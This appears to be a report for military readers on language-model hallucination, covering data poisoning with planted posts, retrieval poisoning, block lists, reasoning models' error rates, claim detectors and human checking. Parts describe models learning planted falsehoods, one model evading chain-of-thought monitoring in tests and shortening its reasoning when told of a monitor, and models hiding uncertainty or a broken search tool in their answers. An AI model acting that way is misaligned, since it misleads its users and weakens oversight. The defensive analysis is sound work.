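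After training on the planted posts, the model reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The claim was most common in public briefings, appearing in 7 of 9. Answers often repeated the false story without the false number. Results varied between the three training runs, which produced 5, 2 and 8 answers with the claim out of 12 each. The planted posts made up 1.76% of the training text, far more than a propagandist could expect to achieve on the open web.

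In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 96% of the time. In a game, a simple program then used their yes-or-no answers to pick the capital from eight cards. It picked the false capital in only 3% to 21% of games, but it picked other wrong cards more often than it did with truthfully trained models. With lighter training on the false capitals, the program still picked the false card for some facts that the model got right when asked directly. A force that tests a model for planted claims should therefore ask it to write a briefing as well as to answer questions.

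### Planted documents and military worries

A false document in the collection an assistant searches needs to closely match only one question to be retrieved, and its place among official files lends it credibility. An adversary could get one in without a break-in if staff load open-source articles or captured papers into the collection. No armed force appears to have published how often this happens, or how often an assistant repeats such a document.

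Adm. Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that the government was working to protect its data sets and systems against attacks he expects from AI agents, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. He gave no example of a successful attack. Much of his speech concerned fakes that deceive people directly, and he said his own staff had made some that an outsider probably couldn't have spotted.

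He also warned that such fakes undermine leaders' confidence in digital information. This can help an adversary even if no model repeats a lie, because a commander who distrusts everything may ignore a true warning.

Chinese military researchers have similar fears. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future, reviews their articles and patent applications. In 2023, researchers at the Academy of Military Science warned that competitors could use generative AI to create fake technical documents and mislead China's defense intelligence. In 2024, a team that had built its own open-source intelligence model wrote that current language models hallucinate too seriously to be used directly for such work. These articles are not official policy, but Haver judges that the Chinese military likely shares their concerns, and that Chinese services could likewise use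 generative AI to mislead Western analysts.

Haver describes a patent application from a Chinese state-owned defense institute that proposes training a military model on reports from human sources, intercepts and imagery. If an opponent had fed the collectors false information, the model would learn that too, and its answers might not show which report the false information came from.

### Defenses and their limits

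Blocking known propaganda sites is the cheapest defense, and operators can do it without retraining the model. But the Pravda network often moves between domains, and its stories spread beyond its own sites. The Decoder reported in 2025 that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites but then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. Developers can also filter training data. *TildeOpen LLM* reports excluding Pravda and other domains under EU sanctions. Both kinds of block list depend on someone identifying the sites, and a former State Department official told Defense One that the United States had given up important tools for detecting foreign influence.

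An allow-list, which limits the assistant to approved sources, avoids that race. It works well for doctrine lookup, where the approved sources are the manuals, but much less well for open-source intelligence, where the only report of a closed pass may be on a local site that nobody has approved. The model may also answer from memory when the approved sources contain nothing on a subject.

Source ratings are more flexible. NewsGuard scores news sites out of 100, and software could display the score beside every citation. The Russian site EADaily scored 12.5. Displaying scores would give readers more warning than chatbots do unprompted. In the Harvard study, only one of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without using it to support a claim explicitly identified the site as a source of disinformation. But a rating describes a site's general record, and a well-rated newspaper can still repeat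 a planted story. New sites and social media accounts may have no rating. NewsGuard also sells its ratings, so it has a commercial interest in the problem it measures.

Cross-checking against classified holdings may be the strongest of these defenses, because the adversary doesn't control a satellite's view of the pass. It is also the slowest, and an assistant cleared only for unclassified work can't do it. The holdings may have nothing on a minor road, or they may contain a report that an analyst based on the same web page. An adversary can also plant the falsehood in the intelligence used for the check. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies backed a false invasion plan with both double agents and fake radio traffic, so German analysts who checked one against the other found that the two agreed.

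## Do reasoning models make up less or more?

On published tests, the newest reasoning models give fewer false answers than the reasoning models of early 2025. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from reasoning, because the models also differ in size, in training text and in how often they decline to answer. The tests are civilian, and developers ran many of them on their own models.

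### What reasoning training changes

Developers turn a language model into a reasoning model through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes steps like those that led to high scores more likely. Before it answers a user, the finished model writes a chain of thought, working text that can run to many pages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of that model's tests and risks, models trained this way learn to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes.

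Writing out its reasoning steps could make a model hallucinate less. The model can notice that two of its statements conflict, such as a claim that a command was founded in 1973 and a claim that it was founded on lessons from a war in 1991. It can also stop to search a document collection or run a calculator, and then correct its draft.

But thinking longer can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Kim and colleagues give the example of people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They often answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Models make similar mistakes when a question misleads them about something they know. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for dealing with hallucination and found that they worked far better on errors that some rewording of the question corrects than on errors that no rewording corrects. Reasoning probably has the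 same limit. If a planner asks for the load limit of a bridge that was never in the training text, a reasoning model may only give a more elaborate guess.

Reasoning training can also lead models to make up more. A model that writes more tends to make more claims, any of which can be false. The scoring used in training may reward guessing over abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues argued ordinary benchmarks do. Models also tend to "snowball" early mistakes, elaborating on a false premise to keep the text coherent.

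### From o1 to GPT-6 Astra

The best-known evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more is the April 2025 system card for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI compared them with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on two tests of recall. SimpleQA has about 4,000 short factual questions, and PersonQA asks for publicly known facts about people.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
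|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

The last column shows the share of questions each model left unanswered, assuming the published rates are shares of all questions. That seems likely because the rates often add up to less than 100%. If so, o3 answered about 29 more of every 100 PersonQA questions than o1 did, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and that smaller models such as o4-mini know less about the world. It also said the cause needed more research.

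This comparison can't show what reasoning training does, because o1 already had it. DeepSeek's models are a better test, since the company built its reasoning model, R1, by adding reasoning training to the base model behind V3. Vectara, which sells software for searching company documents, ranks models by how faithfully they summarize articles. CryptoNewz's *DeepSeek-R1 Hallucinates 4x More Than V3*, which retells a Vectara post, reports that R1 had a hallucination rate of 14.3%, nearly four times V3's. Vectara's analysts found that R1 tended to "overhelp" by adding details that weren't in the article. Some of those details were probably true, so the 14.3% measures how often R1's summaries were unfaithful to the article, not how often they were false.

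OpenAI's later figures mostly improved, though not steadily. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company reported that 9.6% of claims were incorrect, against 12.9% for GPT-4o, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025). AIGazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* gives OpenAI's results for three successive reasoning versions on prompts that imitate real ChatGPT conversations:

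| Model | Claims that were incorrect | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The 40% in the headline is relative to GPT-5.1, which had done worse than GPT-5. Compared with GPT-5, the share of answers with a major error fell by about a fifth.

OpenAI claimed a larger gain for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination test, against 12.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and then changed them back. Astra's rate is well below Sol's in both versions, by a factor of about three in the first and nearly five in the second. OpenAI told Forlini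 that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and set-up, which is a large variation for a rate of 4.2%.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the system card does not even give the number of items in the test. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a margin of error.

The system card describes what is probably the same test. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and had the new models answer again. The company warns that such conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so the rates are much higher than in normal use. The selection probably also makes Astra look better by comparison, because the test contains questions that its predecessors got wrong but few that only Astra would get wrong.

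Astra's advantage was largest at the settings with the least reasoning. This could mean longer reasoning helped Sol catch up, or that Astra's gains came from another part of its training. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Recall, summaries and search

A single hallucination rate for a model is misleading because tests measure at least three abilities. In recall tests, the model answers factual questions without documents. In summary tests, it summarizes a supplied text, and errors are statements that the text does not support. In search tests, it can look for the answer.

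| Ability | Date | Test | Result | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | April 2025 | PersonQA (OpenAI) | wrong: o1 16%, o3 33% | all questions |
| Recall | October 2026 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 (Artificial Analysis) | wrong: Gemini 4 Argon 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon 11% | questions the model did not get right |
| Summary | 2025 | Vectara's ranking | unfaithful: DeepSeek-R1 14.3%, V3 about 4% | summaries |
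| Search | September 2026 | BrowseComp (OpenAI's figures) | right: GPT-6 Astra 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 90.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 90.4% | all questions |
| Mixed chat | September 2026 | OpenAI's internal test | GPT-6 Astra 4.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2% | probably answers |

A model can do well in one row and badly in another because the rows test different abilities, which can conflict. Broad knowledge helps with recall, but it can hurt a summary if the model adds information that isn't in the text. An analyst who asks for a summary of three patrol reports doesn't want unlabeled outside material mixed in, even if it is accurate. Search depends less on memory and more on choosing good pages. Astra and Sol were far apart on OpenAI's internal hallucination test but almost level on BrowseComp, where models look for facts that are hard to find online.

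Less public information is available on summaries than on recall. OpenAI's launch page for Astra lists dozens of tests, but none measures how faithfully the model summarizes, so a staff section that mainly condenses reports learns little from it. Vectara has built a harder version of its ranking from articles it keeps private, which prevents developers from training on them. Software scores the summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes how the limits of the original detector led Vectara to develop a new judge that uses examples labeled by people.

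Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools improved accuracy on Google's FACTS tests. It also notes that Google's own model came first, and that the recall part uses Wikipedia as the standard for correct answers. A model that repeats a mistake in Wikipedia would earn a point.

Search can also fail without the user noticing. OpenAI gave its models tasks that need a search while the search tool was broken, and counted how often the final message omitted this. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol omitted it ten times as often as Astra. Astra's improvement is useful for a ship or a forward unit that may lose its connection to the document collection. OpenAI published the rates only as a chart, and ran the test without the standard instructions that discourage such behavior in its products.

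### A bold model and a cautious one

Suppose an intelligence desk is choosing between two models and asks each one 100 questions. The bold model answers all of them and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The cautious model gets 60 right and 5 wrong, and replies "I don't know" to the other 35.

On an ordinary benchmark, the bold model wins by 70 to 60. But when the cautious model does answer, it is right 92% of the time (60 out of 65), against 70% for the bold one. If a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong answer costs k points, the scores are

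bold: 70 − 30k
cautious: 60 − 5k

and the cautious model is ahead whenever k is above 0.4. The desk should therefore prefer the bold model only if a false statement does less than half as much harm as a true one does good. That is hardly ever so for a report that someone may act on.

The desk's analysts can also use the questions the cautious model leaves unanswered to decide what to check. Suppose they have time to look up 35 answers and always find the truth. With the cautious model, they look up the 35 unanswered questions, and 5 false answers remain. With the bold model, they can't tell which answers are wrong, so they pick 35 at random and catch about 10 or 11 of the 30 errors, leaving 19 or 20.

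The bold model's extra guesses help an analyst who wants a list of companies that might own a ship and will check every name. The cautious model's answers can also be dangerous, because a hurried reader may take "I don't know of any air defenses there" to mean that there are none.

These two models are close to real ones. AA-Omniscience, a recall test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 expert-level questions on six civilian subjects, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*. The company revised the test in October 2026 to remove questions that had become too easy. The net score runs from −100 to 100, rewarding right answers, penalizing wrong ones and giving zero for "I don't know". The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not get right, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial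 one or none.

The next table combines the results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with figures calculated from them, assuming that the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold (invented) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 40 | 100% |
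| Cautious (invented) | 60% | 5% | 35% | 55 | 12.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 36% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | at most 66% | at most 18% | at least 16% | 48 | at most 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 48% | 2–4% | about half or more | at most 46 | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers, but also at least four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, but it doesn't fully answer about half or more of the questions. Neither model is clearly right for every team, and a buyer who looked at only one of these measures could easily pick the wrong one.

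The hallucination rate is particularly easy to misread on its own, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. In the September edition of the ranking, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that can store few facts.

The best net scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the leader scored just above zero, so the best models were wrong nearly as often as they were right. By about April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 33, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. GPT-5.5 was then the most accurate model, with 57% right, but its score of 20 implies that it was wrong on about 37%. GPT-6 Astra led in September with 44, which can't be compared with the scores in the table because the October revision changed the questions.

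More reasoning effort seems to add little to recall. Astra scored 44 at its "high" setting and 43 at the next one up. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each gained about one point of accuracy from a one-step increase in effort. These are all high settings, so the comparison doesn't show how much reasoning helps over none at all. But it fits the view that if a model can't recall a fact after some reasoning, more reasoning won't help.

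### Does the written reasoning help a checker?

Some assistants display the chain of thought or a summary of it, which can help a reviewer. If a fuel estimate wrongly assumes "three lifts a day", a logistics officer can spot the error in the displayed reasoning without redoing the calculation. The reasoning may also include a doubt that the answer leaves out. For example, a model might write that a ship's manifest doesn't give a pump's purpose, then call the pump a weapons part in its answer.

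OpenAI checks its own models for this kind of gap. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff with both Astra and Sol, and used another model to check their chains of thought and actions for bad behavior, including concealed uncertainty. Across all categories, the checking model raised lower-severity flags on 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's. Concealed uncertainty was among the categories flagged less often for Astra than for Sol.

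Some of that drop may have occurred because Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI announced this difference on the launch page in September 2026, based on tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. The company attributed it to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems with fewer written steps. Astra still appeared to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. The system card also reports a decline on OpenAI's standard monitoring tests, and reports that just telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its chain of thought.

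These tests looked for misconduct, such as sabotage or deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI did not measure whether factual errors had become harder to spot. Fewer written steps still give a fact-checker less to inspect. According to the system card, Astra can do many more tasks without any written reasoning than earlier models could, including some that require an immediate number. Asked for a bridge's load limit, for example, the model may answer "60 tonnes" without showing any working.

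The chain of thought is most useful for checking calculations and conclusions drawn from several documents, and least useful for checking recalled facts, which models are most prone to making up. Even a long and consistent chain of thought is poor evidence that the answer is correct, because a model can reason coherently from a false premise. A reviewer can use the text to find inputs worth checking, but should not take a lack of stated doubt as reassurance.

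### What carries over to military analysis

None of these test results comes from military analytic work. AA-Omniscience covers business, law, health, software, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. The Army War College examined four recent models by voice but did not count their false statements.

The trade-off between accuracy and abstention very probably carries over to military questions, because it depends on how developers trained and scored a model and not on the subject. The percentages don't carry over, because military questions often concern the rarely mentioned facts that models are worst at recalling, and many concern facts that exist only in classified files. A model without access to those files can be right about them only by luck, so what matters is whether it declines to answer.

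Questions in other languages are another reason for caution. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial guide to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 12.1% of questions wrongly and 55.2% with "unsure" on a multilingual test of facts, so it got at most about a third right. The guide presents this as good calibration, and for an intelligence desk it is, but analysts would have to find more than half of the answers themselves. On another test, the model rejected 80% of false premises, so it could still invent a rule when a question assumes one that doesn't exist.

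Alansari and Luqman (2026) wrote 827 Arabic questions for *HalluScore* and had people mark the answers of 17 models, including reasoning models. The markers also flagged answers that got the main point right but added fabricated facts, a useful category for models that write at length. In Alansari and Luqman's earlier work, names and numbers triggered hallucinations most often, and intelligence reports are full of both. Most of the 827 are questions that models had already answered wrongly, so the test is better for comparing models than for predicting an error rate.

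An armed force could settle much of this itself with a small test. It would ask each model a few hundred questions drawn from the force's own files, including some that have no answer, and count the right, wrong and declined replies. Running the same model at its lowest and highest reasoning settings would also isolate the effect of reasoning effort, which comparisons between different models cannot do.

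## Can software detect false statements before anyone acts on them?

Software can catch many false statements, but it misses some and flags many true ones. If 2% of a model's claims are false, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the true claims gives more than five false alarms for every real error it catches. Nearly all published tests of such detectors are civilian. The only one that seems to have used military documents comes from a contractor and includes no error rates for them.

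### Checking each claim against a source

One kind of detector compares an answer with documents:

1. Software splits the answer into single claims. "The brigade has 30 fuel trucks and needs 180,000 gallons" becomes two.
2. It searches a document collection for the passages closest to each claim.
3. A language model reads the claim with those passages and labels it supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
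4. The software highlights the doubtful claims for a reader, or has a model rewrite them.

This method can catch an invented rule or a misread number, but it fails when the source is false or outdated, and it can't flag an exception that the answer leaves out.

Many military statements cannot be checked against a document. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested a checker that automatically labeled any claim about an individual patient as unverifiable, since a guideline cannot confirm it. Similarly, a checker that could search only manuals could not verify a claim about today's fuel stock.

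### Asking the same question again

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, measures that disagreement. The software asks the question several times with some randomness, then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "60 tonnes" and "the limit is 60 tonnes" count as one. In its simplest form, the entropy is

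H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose that ten answers about a bridge split into four for 60 tonnes, three for 45 and three for 30. H is then about 1.57. If all ten answers are "60 tonnes", H is 0. The software raises a warning when H passes a threshold that the operator has chosen.

SelfCheckGPT applies the same idea to longer texts. It compares each sentence of a main answer with several other answers to the same question, according to *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025).

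Both methods suit confabulations, but they miss an error that the model repeats every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this on four open models with trivia and science questions, drawing 15 extra answers to each question. Detectors were scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that the model repeated. In several tests, it tended to rate repeated errors as less suspicious than correct answers.

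Larger models made fewer varying errors, but their repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that holds for newer models, this method will miss a growing share of their errors.

Asking a different model helps detect false statements more than asking the same model again. Llama 3.1 70B, an American model, consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B, a Chinese model, repeated a wrong answer. That figure covers one pair of models, and planted falsehoods or common myths could mislead both.

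### A second model as judge, and the model's own confidence

An operator can also give a second model the question, the answer and any source text, and ask whether the answer contains unsupported statements. This takes no special training, but the second model can make the same mistakes as the first. Haque and colleagues warn of an "echo chamber" in which one faulty model confirms another's errors.

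Judges also do worse on long sources. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, scored detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed errors and false flags. Their judge scored 0.71 on sources shorter than 1,000 characters and 0.62 on those longer than 5,000, about two pages. Several other detectors fell to around 0.5. Army manuals run to hundreds of pages, so a checker needs a good search step to find the few relevant paragraphs for the judge.

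The method that takes the least computation is to ask the model how sure it is, or whether its own answer is true. This misses errors the model makes with confidence. When Tan and colleagues asked models whether their answers were true, the AUROC scores were 0.67 to 0.85 on varying errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on repeated ones. The method did better than semantic entropy on repeated errors, but not by enough to make it reliable.

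In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 civilian datasets and found that a model's stated confidence was much more useful for some tasks and models than for others. A confidence threshold that works for one model may therefore fail for its successor, so a force would have to retest it with every upgrade.

Other detectors read a model's internal signals while it writes. Li and colleagues found that access to these signals raised the best performance a detector could achieve but did not guarantee a gain in every setting. A military that rents a commercial model normally cannot see them.

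### HemingwAI

*HemingwAI* (Adams and Banerjee, 2026) describes a claim checker that the contractor ASRC Federal built for military use. The software checks each claim against reference documents, links the reader to the exact page, and uses a small model to rate the answer for completeness, relevance and subjectivity. It can run on a network with no outside connection. The paper appeared in April 2026 in the proceedings of the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition research symposium.

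The company tested it on HaluBench, a civilian collection of about 15,000 questions and answers, each with a source passage and a label stating whether the answer contains a hallucination. On random runs of 100 items, HemingwAI was 11% to 21% more accurate than Llama 3.2, an open model that the team prompted to spot hallucinations by itself. The gain held across runs, so it is probably real, but there are reasons to doubt that it means much:

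- The baseline was weak. The text versions of Llama 3.2 have only one or three billion parameters, and the paper doesn't state which one the team used. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, list the smaller version at 50.3% on another civilian test, where guessing scores 50%.
- The baseline may not have seen the source passages. The team loaded them into HemingwAI's search system, but its description of the Llama test mentions only the question and the answer. If Llama worked without them, much of the gain came from having the source to hand.
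- Others had reported similar gains. Patronus AI, the company behind HaluBench, had already claimed a 13.3% improvement for its own checker over an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.
- The paper gives one accuracy figure per run and doesn't separate missed errors from false flags. A reader needs both, because a checker that passes everything can look accurate if most answers are right.

A vendor's test against a weak baseline can show that a product is useful. Here, looking up sources worked better than a small model's unaided verdict. The test doesn't establish whether the product is better than other checkers or how many false statements it would miss.

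The pilot used Army doctrine, and ASRC Federal's own experts chose the questions and assessed the answers. They reported "strong alignment" between the software and human evaluation but gave no figure. In one convincing example, the language model had expanded PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI marked the contradiction and linked to the paragraph with the correct term, "Priority Intelligence Requirements", so an officer could confirm the error in seconds.

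HemingwAI's "confidence score" is the share of an answer's claims that the software traced to its documents, so an answer with 18 of 22 claims traced scores 81.8%. The score is not the probability that the answer is right. The four untraced claims may be true, and an answer that faithfully repeats a superseded manual could score 100%.

In the paper's main example, a comparison of the 2025 and 2022 editions of the Army's operations manual scored 100%. The company's experts confirmed the result, but the paper's reference list includes only the 2025 edition, so outsiders can't tell which text supported the claims about the 2022 edition.

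### What independent tests have found

Detectors do much better on errors written deliberately for testing than on errors that models make by themselves. In HaluEval, one of the collections that Chen and colleagues used, a language model wrote wrong answers on request, and a specially trained detector scored an F1 of 0.996. No detector reached 0.7 on the three collections of errors that models had made by themselves. The results table in Patronus AI's *Hallucination Detection (Lynx)* lists HaluEval as part of HaluBench, so some of HemingwAI's test items were probably deliberate errors, which are easier to detect.

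Bergeron and colleagues compared several checkers, and the best reached about 77% to 78% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of false claims caught and the share of true claims passed. Their own checker scored 75.7%, nearly matching GPT-4o, and with four billion parameters it is small enough for an organization to run on its own hardware. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer checkers may do better.

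A detector's score can also vary widely with the material. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports that MiniCheck-7B, a widely used checker, had an AUROC of 0.63 on one dataset and 0.83 on another. A force would therefore have to test a checker on its own documents.

The audit by Masimov and colleagues is the closest civilian match to checking claims against military doctrine, because cardiology guidelines also contain exact thresholds and appear in successive editions. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, and GPT-4.1 mini checked the claims in its answers against recent guidelines. The researchers then examined all 606 flags by hand, and a doctor confirmed which were real errors.

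| What the flag pointed to | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real error | 284 | 47% |
| A correct claim that the checker misjudged | 235 | 39% |
| A claim that another source supported | 50 | 8% |
| A claim from a different edition | 37 | 6% |

The checker flagged 36% to 41% of the known errors in a single run and 71% to 80% in three runs combined.

The doctor also reviewed 100 claims that the checker had passed, without seeing its verdicts. This review suggests that 3.2% of the 14,274 passed claims were wrong, or about 450, with a margin of error from 95 to 963. The central estimate is higher than the number of real errors the checker flagged. Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in 1.7% of final answers, but that counts only errors the checker was still flagging at the end, so the true share is probably much higher.

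Automatic rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 real errors still flagged in the final answers. In some cases the checker had flagged a correct claim, and the model changed it to a false one. A military tool should probably show the warning beside the original sentence and let a person decide whether to change it.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and 20 are false. A detector catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones:

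- false claims flagged: 0.9 × 20 = 18
- true claims flagged: 0.1 × 980 = 98
- false claims missed: 2

The detector raises 116 flags, and only 18 of them, or 16%, point to a real error. It classifies 90% of claims correctly, but true claims outnumber false ones by 49 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms produces far more wrong flags than correct ones.

The flags still help the reader a good deal. At two minutes a claim, checking the 116 flagged claims takes almost four hours, while checking all 1,000 would take 33. If the reader resolves every flag correctly, the share of false claims falls from 2% to 0.2%. Even then, if errors are independent, about 8% of 40-claim summaries would contain at least one false claim.

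About five of every six flags are false alarms, and a reader who learns this may start dismissing flags, which would let the 18 real errors through. Flagging whole documents is nearly useless, because a 40-claim summary would carry between four and five flags on average, and about 99% of summaries would have at least one.

This problem doesn't show up in published tests because their collections contain so many errors. In Chen and colleagues' collection, 35% of the answers contained a hallucination. If 350 of 1,000 claims were false, the detector above would raise 380 flags, and 83% would be correct. With a better language model, a smaller share of the flags would be correct. If only 2 claims in 1,000 were false, that share would be less than 2%.

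The next table applies published detection rates to the 1,000 claims. The trained detector comes from *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which reports results from the best of five training runs. The judge's false-alarm rates, meaning how often it flagged good answers, are calculated from its published scores. The tests all scored whole answers, so the table assumes the rates also hold for single claims.

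| Detector | False caught | True wrongly flagged | Flags | Real | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 10% | 116 | 18 | 2 |
| Trained detector, *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | 78.5% | 10% | 114 | 16 | 4 |
| Judge on short web sources, Chen and colleagues | 86% | about 20.5% | 218 | 17 | 3 |
| Judge on mixed, longer sources, Chen and colleagues | 82% | about 29% | 300 | 16 | 4 |

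The worked example is therefore more favorable than these results, though some flags counted as wrong may be correct. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) found that the people who labeled RAGTruth, the dataset used to test the trained detector, missed a substantial number of hallucinations.

An operator can cut the number of false alarms by requiring two detectors to agree, though by less than if the detectors made mistakes independently. With independent mistakes, both would flag only 1% of true claims, and the worked example would have 26 flags, 16 of them real. When Masimov and colleagues had a stronger model review a checker's flags, it upheld 82% of the correct flags but also 48% of the mistaken ones. At those rates, the 116 flags in the worked example would fall to about 62, of which 15 would be real, and 5 false claims would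 get through.

Disagreement between detectors can also help a reader choose what to check first. Among the claims the first checker had passed, the doctor found errors in 3 of the 11 that the second model disputed and in 2 of the other 89. These numbers are small, but they suggest starting with the disputed claims.

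## Can people check a model's output when time is short?

A reader can verify perhaps ten claims in a model's draft in half an hour, so the result of the check depends mostly on which ten they choose. The best military evidence on how readily people accept a machine's wrong advice comes from West Point cadets who identified aircraft in pictures. The experiments with text from language models used civilian tasks.

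### Approval without verification

An officer approves a report by agreeing that it can go out. To verify it, the officer has to compare its claims with something other than the report itself. The signature looks the same either way. Verification needs four things:

- Access to the source. A reader who has only a summary of an intercepted call can't check what the caller said.
- Competence. It took an expert to catch the outdated question in the Army's doctrine test.
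- Time. In two minutes a reader can see whether a report makes sense, but not whether it is true.
- Authority to stop. A junior analyst who finds an error at the last minute has to be able to hold the report, even if a general is waiting for it.

The knowledge needed to check a model's output and the authority to act on it often belong to different people. In the Chinese ship episode, the analyst had the intelligence about the cargo, while the officials who called off the boarding had the authority. A commander who reads a translated intercept has the authority to act on it but may not know the original language.

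The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", a person who must approve a machine's output before anyone acts on it. That rule alone guarantees none of the four. One of CNN's sources, quoted by Outlook India, said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

### Thirty minutes for forty claims

If checking a claim takes three minutes, checking a 40-claim draft takes two hours. The three minutes are an assumption, and actual times vary. Looking up a unit's number may take one minute, while tracing an intercept may take an hour. At three minutes per claim, a reader with 30 minutes can check ten claims. If one of the 40 is false and the reader picks at random, the chance of checking it is 25%. For a 95% chance, the reader would have to check 38 claims, which would take 114 minutes.

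A reader does much better by starting with the claims the decision depends on. Suppose the decision depends on 8 of the 40 claims, and the false claim is equally likely to be any of the 40.

| Outcome | Ten claims at random | Eight decisive claims and two others |
|---|---|---|
| Reader finds the false claim | 25% | 25% |
| A false decisive claim remains | 15% | 0% |
| A false minor claim remains | 60% | 75% |

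Both readers find the error equally often, but only the random reader can leave the commander with a false claim that changes the decision. The other reader's 0% risk of doing so assumes that they picked the right eight claims and that every check works. They can pick the claims by asking, for each one, whether the commander would act differently if it were false. Sorting takes time, so this reader might check seven or eight claims instead of ten.

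In the invented fuel estimate, the number of truck lifts was decisive. In the ship report, the decision seems to have depended on a single claim about what the ship was carrying. Even a reader with very little time could have checked these points first.

Neither method finds what a draft leaves out. A missing dissent or exception is not among the 40 claims, so the reader also needs a few minutes to read the key paragraphs of the original.

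Random checks are still useful for measuring how often the tool makes errors. If a unit checks ten random claims in each of 30 drafts during a quiet period, it will have checked 300 claims. At an error rate of 2%, it would find about six false ones, enough for a rough estimate of the tool's error rate on the unit's own work.

### Wrong advice about aircraft

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on wrong output or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. The opposite mistake, discarding output that deserves trust, is called algorithm aversion.

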